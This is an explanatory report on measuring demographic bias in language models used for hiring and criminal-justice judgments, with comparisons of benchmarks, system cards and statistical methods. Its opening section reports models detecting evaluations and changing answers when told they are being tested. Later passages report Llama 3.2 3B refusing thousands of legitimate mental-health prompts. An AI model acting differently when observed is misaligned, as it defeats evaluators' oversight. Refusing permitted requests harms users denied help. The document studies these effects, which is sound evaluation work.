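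Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, found a similar problem with tests in general. They gave 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, but a question that worked well for one model could produce scores little better than guessing for another. The source of the real transcripts also mattered, because every model rated those written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most realistic. Two models that are equally good at spotting tests can therefore get different scores because of the question or the transcripts.

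A model that recognizes a test when asked may not have recognized it while answering, or changed its answer because of it. *Value Leakage* (2026) provides some causal evidence from a task about donations, where telling models that the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the influence of their own values on their answers. That task didn't test racial or gender bias, and the announcement may have worked as an instruction to behave well. A tester could add the same announcement to a hiring test. If the gap between groups shrinks, the model can at least adjust its behavior when it is told about the test.

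The results from Vohra and Ravikiran can't show whether recognizing a test causes ties, because whenever the applications were otherwise identical, the models tied them and usually recognized the test. Whatever the cause, a tie between otherwise identical applications provides little evidence about how a model would choose between different ones. The ratings of single applications and the disguised rankings are more informative.

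### Adding a real company

Karvonen and Marks argue that most hiring tests are too simple. They used real IT résumés and varied the applicant's apparent race and gender. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against discrimination. In the simple version of the test, the four open models had racial gaps of less than 2 percentage points.

The realistic version added a company's name, location and a description of its culture taken from its careers page. With details from Meta, Mistral Small 24B's gap in interview rates rose from 2 to 11 points in favor of Black applicants. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. Across all the company details and hiring conditions, interview rates differed by up to 12 points, always in favor of Black and female applicants. Gender gaps were generally smaller than racial ones.

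The gaps were about as large after Karvonen and Marks removed the phrases in Meta's description that praised diversity and could have led the models to favor underrepresented groups. Details from General Motors and Palantir also produced gaps in the same direction.

They also tested whether the models' internal representation of race was responsible for the gaps. Using separate invented cases, they measured how each open model's internal activity differed between demographic groups, then held that difference at a neutral midpoint while the model judged résumés. The gaps fell below 2.5 points. The same change also worked when résumés signaled race through membership in a college's alumni group. Before the change, the models had favored historically Black colleges over Georgetown and Emory. This is good evidence that the models were responding to race, even when no name revealed it.

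It is less clear why company details bring out the gap. They may change how many applicants are close to the threshold, which would make a small preference affect more decisions. The top-10% instruction almost certainly does this, and Claude 4 Sonnet rejected so many people when given it that the researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead. Reporting the acceptance rate for each version would help show whether the preference grew stronger or the threshold shifted. The prompts also always included instructions against discrimination, so the results don't show what company details do without them.

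### Sorting people into roles

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, found bias in the opposite direction. They first gave GPT-4 ordinary bias tests, which it passed almost perfectly. When a question about a stereotype lacked enough information to answer it, GPT-4 declined to guess 98% of the time. On 70 yes-or-no decisions, it said yes at nearly the same rate for every racial and gender group.

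Bai and colleagues then asked eight models to match people with words or roles. In one example, GPT-4 assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant ones to "black". In another test, GPT-4 wrote profiles of a Black and a White job candidate, then recommended one for an executive position and the other for a secretarial one. It more often recommended the Black candidate for the lower-status job. The supplement gives a rate of 70% to 84% for this type of decision, depending on the version of the test; an unbiased rate would be 50%. In the largest set of decisions about gender and careers, GPT-4 followed the stereotype 86% of the time, for instance by choosing Ben to lead a workshop on management and Julia to lead one on weddings.

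The evidence on crime is weaker. In the same set of decisions, GPT-4 linked Black people with guilt 55% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance, and five of the eight models refused to answer.

The gap nearly vanished when GPT-4 judged one candidate at a time. It said yes to 96% of White candidates for the lower-status job and to everyone else for either job. GPT-4 may still have had the preference, because a large gap can't appear when it says yes to almost everyone.

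The design is also limited as a test of decisions because GPT-4 wrote the candidates' profiles itself, so the two candidates were not a matched pair. If it gave the White candidate more management experience, the profiles were already biased, and this may have led to the recommendation. Giving the model two fixed profiles and swapping the names would show how much of the bias comes from the choice itself.

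### Can these results be squared with the null?

Differences in the prompts may explain why Karvonen and Marks found more bias than Vohra and Ravikiran. Vohra and Ravikiran used short prompts with no company details, and Karvonen and Marks also found little bias with similarly simple prompts. The small advantage for Black names in the hiring and lending ratings is also in the same direction as the larger gaps found with company details. But the two teams tested different models and résumés, so newer models may also be less sensitive to such details.

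Bai and colleagues' findings concern how a model assigns different options to different people, which none of the three formats in the later test required. A model can consider two applicants equally qualified and still choose the man for the management workshop when it has to send each of them to a different workshop. Bai and colleagues also tested models from 2024 or earlier, so current models may not sort people this way.

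One experiment could test both explanations. A tester could give the same recent models the same borderline résumés with a short prompt, with company details, and with unrelated text as long as the company details. The tester could then ask the models to assign pairs of applicants to two different jobs. If only the company details produce a gap in interviews, the length of the prompt isn't responsible. If the interview decisions are even but the job assignments follow stereotypes, an employer couldn't safely use either result to predict the other.

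## Comparing models and repeating the measurement

Prompts, answer formats and company details can all change the measured gap between groups, so comparing gaps from different tests is a poor way to judge which model is more biased. In a fair comparison, the tester gives both models the same files, cues and wording, and scores their answers by the same rules. The tester also has to know exactly which model produced each answer, which can be difficult.

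### Holding everything except the model constant

A product name doesn't identify a model precisely enough, because a developer can change the version behind it. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI released with the model, says that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from the figures published at launch. A tester should record the full version name, such as "gpt-4.1-2025-04-14", and the dates of the test.

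The way a tester accesses a model can also affect the results. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Safeguards can also send a question to a different model. The testing company Vals AI ran the earlier Claude Fable 5 with an optional setting that sent refused questions to Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on a set of graduate-level science questions with this setting, but only 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. The other model therefore correctly answered more than a third of the questions. If a crime prompt triggered a similar switch, the tester would be measuring the wrong model's bias.

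One company may use different reasoning settings for different tests. In an August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI explains that it runs capability tests at the highest reasoning setting and safety tests at the lowest one available to users, because most usage is at that level. A bias result from the lowest setting may not apply to an employer who uses the highest. Two models rarely have equivalent settings, so the tester should compare them at their defaults and, if the budget allows, at their highest settings.

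Because models have different thresholds, the tester should find borderline files for each model, combine them into one set, and give every model the whole set.

An evaluation should count refusals separately for each group. Suppose a model is given 1,000 matched pairs of applications, refuses to judge 40 of the Black versions and 10 of the White ones, and accepts half of the rest in each group. There is no gap among the applications it judges, but across all applications it accepts 48.0% of the Black versions and 49.5% of the White ones, a gap of 1.5 points. The second gap is the relevant one if applications the model refuses to judge go no further.

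In *HALF*, Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) found that Meta's Llama 3.2 3B refused more than 6,200 prompts in a mental health test and blocked legitimate requests when they contained words such as "minor" or "teenager". They scored the empty answers as unfair. This is defensible because some groups got less help, but a reader who sees only the score can't tell a refusal from a prejudiced answer.

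### The difference between two gaps

As with answer formats, two models don't necessarily differ just because one has a significant gap and the other doesn't. In this invented example, two models judge the same 4,000 matched pairs, each from a different file:

| | Only the White name got a yes | Only the Black name got a yes | Gap in favor of White names | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 224 | 176 | 1.2 points | 0.2 to 2.2 |
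| Model B | 212 | 188 | 0.6 points | −0.4 to 1.6 |

Model A's gap is significant and Model B's isn't. But if just 12 of Model B's 400 discordant pairs had gone the other way, the two models would have had identical results. The tester needs an interval for the difference between the gaps, which is 0.6 points. If the two results are independent, its standard error is:

SE of the difference = √(SE of gap A² + SE of gap B²)

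Both standard errors are 0.5 points, so the standard error of the difference is 0.71, and the 95% interval runs from −0.8 to 2.0 points. The test provides no good evidence that the models differ.

Results from the same files usually aren't independent, because a file that is borderline for one model is often borderline for the other. The tester can therefore get a more precise estimate by subtracting Model B's White-minus-Black difference from Model A's for each file and averaging the results. The standard error is the standard deviation of those results divided by the square root of the number of files. If the two models' differences have a correlation of 0.4, the standard error falls to 0.55 and the interval narrows to −0.5 to 1.7, which still includes zero.

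Detecting a true difference of 0.6 points with 80% probability would take about 44,000 pairs per model if the results were independent, or about 26,000 with that correlation. Most published hiring tests are too small for this. Even in the large audit by Gao and colleagues, the gaps for Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini differed by only 0.23 points, less than the margin of error of about 0.35 points on GPT-5.4-mini's gap alone. Gemini 2.5 Flash's gap of 0.37 points was significant, while GPT-5.4-mini's gap of 0.14 points was not.

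Ranking many models makes false differences more likely. Fourteen models form 91 pairs, so even if all the models had the same true gap, about four or five pairs would differ significantly at the 5% level. Publishing the gaps with their confidence intervals is safer than publishing a numbered ranking.

### What developers publish

Developers' own reports are an obvious place to look for comparable figures, but the bias results in them say little about hiring or crime.

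In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports one bias test, called first-person fairness. A user gives a name that is more common among men or among women, such as Brian or Ashley, and then makes a request, such as asking for a fairy tale. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, compares the replies and rates them for harmful stereotypes. The test has more than 600 prompts, and OpenAI presents the scores in a chart. The system card for GPT-5.5 includes the same test.

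This is a matched-pair test of how a model treats its own user, which the hiring tests don't measure. But the cue signals only gender, and the model doesn't judge an applicant or a suspect, so the test can't show whether GPT-5.6 would favor one candidate over another.

The choice of prompts also complicates comparisons between models. OpenAI selected prompts that produced high rates of bias in GPT-4o-mini. If two models are equally biased overall but show it on different prompts, a test made of the first model's failures will make the second look fairer. So newer models may score better partly because the prompts target an older model's weaknesses.

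OpenAI also divides the score by ten, because it considers the prompts about ten times as difficult as ordinary requests. The result is an estimate of bias in ordinary use, and its accuracy depends on that factor. Dividing every score by ten doesn't change which model scores better, but it makes the differences between models look smaller.

The sections of the GPT-6 Astra card on model safety, health and alignment cover subjects such as self-harm, factual errors and deception, but contain no test of gender or racial bias. Without a figure to compare, they don't show whether the model is more biased than GPT-5.6.

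Anthropic writes in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model performs similarly to its predecessors on prompts about "bias and integrity". The comparison is useful to readers who already know how the predecessors performed on those prompts. It doesn't show that the model has no gap between groups, and similar overall performance could hide a change for one group or one kind of task.

### What a near-perfect BBQ score leaves untested

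Public question sets make comparisons easier because anyone can run them on any model. One of the most widely used is BBQ, which Parrish and colleagues published in 2022 and which consists of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes. A question in its style might describe a Black man and a White man waiting outside a courtroom and ask which of them is on trial for robbery. The possible answers are the Black man, the White man and "not enough information", which is correct. A second version adds a fact that identifies the defendant, and the model should name him even if the answer contradicts the stereotype. Without the second version, a model could get a perfect score by always declining to answer.

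A low score on BBQ is much more informative than a score near 100%. A model that guesses from stereotypes on BBQ may well do so elsewhere. But every question has a correct answer, so a model that favors White names only in borderline cases could still answer all of them correctly.

A hiring form may also have no option for "not enough information". In tests by Bai and colleagues, GPT-4 did almost perfectly on questions that offered this option, but still tended to follow stereotypes when it had to assign candidates to roles.

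BBQ also can't replace a portrayal test, because its questions don't involve inventing a nurse or a robber. It provides little evidence about dialect because it usually names the groups openly. Its questions have been public for years, so they may be in a newer model's training data.

### Rankings that change with the task

Mekky and colleagues built HALF to test models on tasks closer to their actual uses. They combined 12 datasets from nine areas and weighted each area by the harm that a biased answer could cause. Medicine, law, hiring and mental health have a weight of 3; education, recommendations and translation have a weight of 2; and news summaries and general chat have a weight of 1. The overall score is the weighted average, from 0 to 100, and a higher score means a fairer model.

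The hiring test pairs real résumés with job descriptions, changes only the candidate's gender or ethnicity, and compares acceptance rates. The legal test has a model classify cases from the European Court of Human Rights and compares its accuracy across groups defined by state, gender and age. This test does not cover race or criminal verdicts. The table shows results for these two tests, for BBQ and overall, all on the same scale. The plain average gives each of the 12 datasets equal weight.

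| Model | BBQ | Hiring | Legal | Plain average | Harm-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 76 | 71 | 28 | 60.9 | 60.7 |
| o4-mini | 55 | 71 | 21 | 55.5 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55 | 67 | 40 | 56.6 | 57.9 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 57 | 51 | 43 | 52.7 | 52.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 60 | 68 | 33 | 48.6 | 47.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 37 | 22 | 78 | 45.8 | 44.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23 | 13 | 75 | 42.5 | 43.3 |
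| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 47 | 78 | 42.7 | 41.6 |

The hiring and legal rankings are nearly opposite, with a rank correlation of about −0.9. Someone who chose a model for legal work by its hiring score would pick one of the two models with the lowest legal scores.

Differences in the models' overall accuracy on the legal task probably explain part of this reversal. The Llama models scored only 12% to 25% on the paper's measure of accuracy, with differences of less than 2 percentage points between groups. The models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored 46% to 60%, with differences of 5 to 7 points. Mekky and colleagues suggest that better legal reasoning may make a model more sensitive to demographic traits. But a model that gets most cases wrong for every group has little room to show a gap. Relative to the accuracy scores, the differences are more similar, at roughly 8% for the Llama models and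 11% for the others.

Contrary to the paper's main claim, weighting by harm doesn't substantially change the ranking. Compared with the plain average of the 12 datasets, it only swaps two pairs of adjacent models, o4-mini with GPT-4.1-mini and the two lowest-ranked Llama models. The paper's "unweighted" column matches the BBQ scores alone, not that average. GPT-4.1 is second on BBQ but fifth on both the plain average and the harm-weighted score. The results therefore show that BBQ alone ranks the models differently from a broader set of tasks.

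The choice of datasets matters more than the weights. DeepSeek V3's lowest score, an 8, comes from a medical test of whether misleading cues sway a model's diagnosis, which isn't a test of bias against any group. Without that dataset, DeepSeek V3's weighted score would rise from 52.1 to about 57.5, and it would overtake o4-mini.

A similar problem affects the finding about reasoning. On the high-harm tasks, o4-mini, which reasons before it answers, averaged 64.3, compared with 53.9 for the three other models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Its advantage came from medicine and mental health. In hiring it scored 71 while the other three averaged 69, and in law it scored 21 while they averaged 34. For jobs and crime, a separate result for each task is more useful than any overall score.

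### Repeating the test after a version change

OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on September 3, 2026 and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17, less than eleven weeks later. At that pace, a baseline measurement soon describes an old model, and its value depends on whether someone can repeat it.

The safest way to measure a change is to run the old and new versions side by side on the same files and calculate an interval for the difference between their gaps. Running the old version twice shows how much the result varies when the model hasn't changed. If the developer has withdrawn the old version, only its saved answers remain, but the tester can rescore them under the current rules.

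Portrayal tests should use the same reference table for both versions of a model. If a model makes 95% of its nurses women in both years while women's share of nurses in the labor force rises from 85% to 87%, the gap falls from 10 points to 8 even though the model's answers are the same. Updating the table is sensible, but the tester should then recalculate the old gap with the new table.

If the test has to change, for instance because a prompt no longer works, the tester should run the old and new versions on the same model. Otherwise the effect of the new prompt could look like a change in bias. Keeping some files unpublished also helps, because a new model that does better on the published files but not on comparable private ones may have learned the test.

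### What a baseline report must contain

*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues against fixing a pass mark, such as a selection-rate ratio of 80%, for systems whose uses nobody can fully predict. It recommends disclosing how a system works in context and testing it under different design choices and inputs, so that people can judge fairness for their own use. For a bias baseline, that means publishing enough for a stranger to rerun the test and reach a different verdict. The report should include:

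- Every prompt word for word, including the system prompt, all the alternative wordings and the order of any lists.
- The case files, names and other cues, with the schedule that paired them. If some files stay private, the report should state how many and how the tester made them.
- The full version name of each model, the test dates, the access route, the temperature, the reasoning setting, and whether another model could answer in its place.
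- The reference tables with their source and year, and the row used for each job or offense.
- Every raw answer, including refusals and malformed replies, with counts by group.
- The coding rules, the model or people who applied them, and their error rate on a hand-checked sample.
- The scoring code, the comparisons planned in advance, and any that the tester added later.
- The rates for each group, the gaps with their intervals, and the smallest gap the test could reliably detect.

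Raw answers and settings matter because even well-resourced testers make mistakes. Nineteen days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI revised the model's published health scores because it had misconfigured the original test.

The detection limit, the smallest true gap that a test has an 80% chance of finding at the 5% significance level, is about 2.8 times the standard error of the gap. For Model B in the example above, that is 1.4 points. Reporting "no significant gap" for Model B would be accurate, but a later tester who finds a one-point gap needs to know that the first test had only about an even chance of detecting a gap that size.
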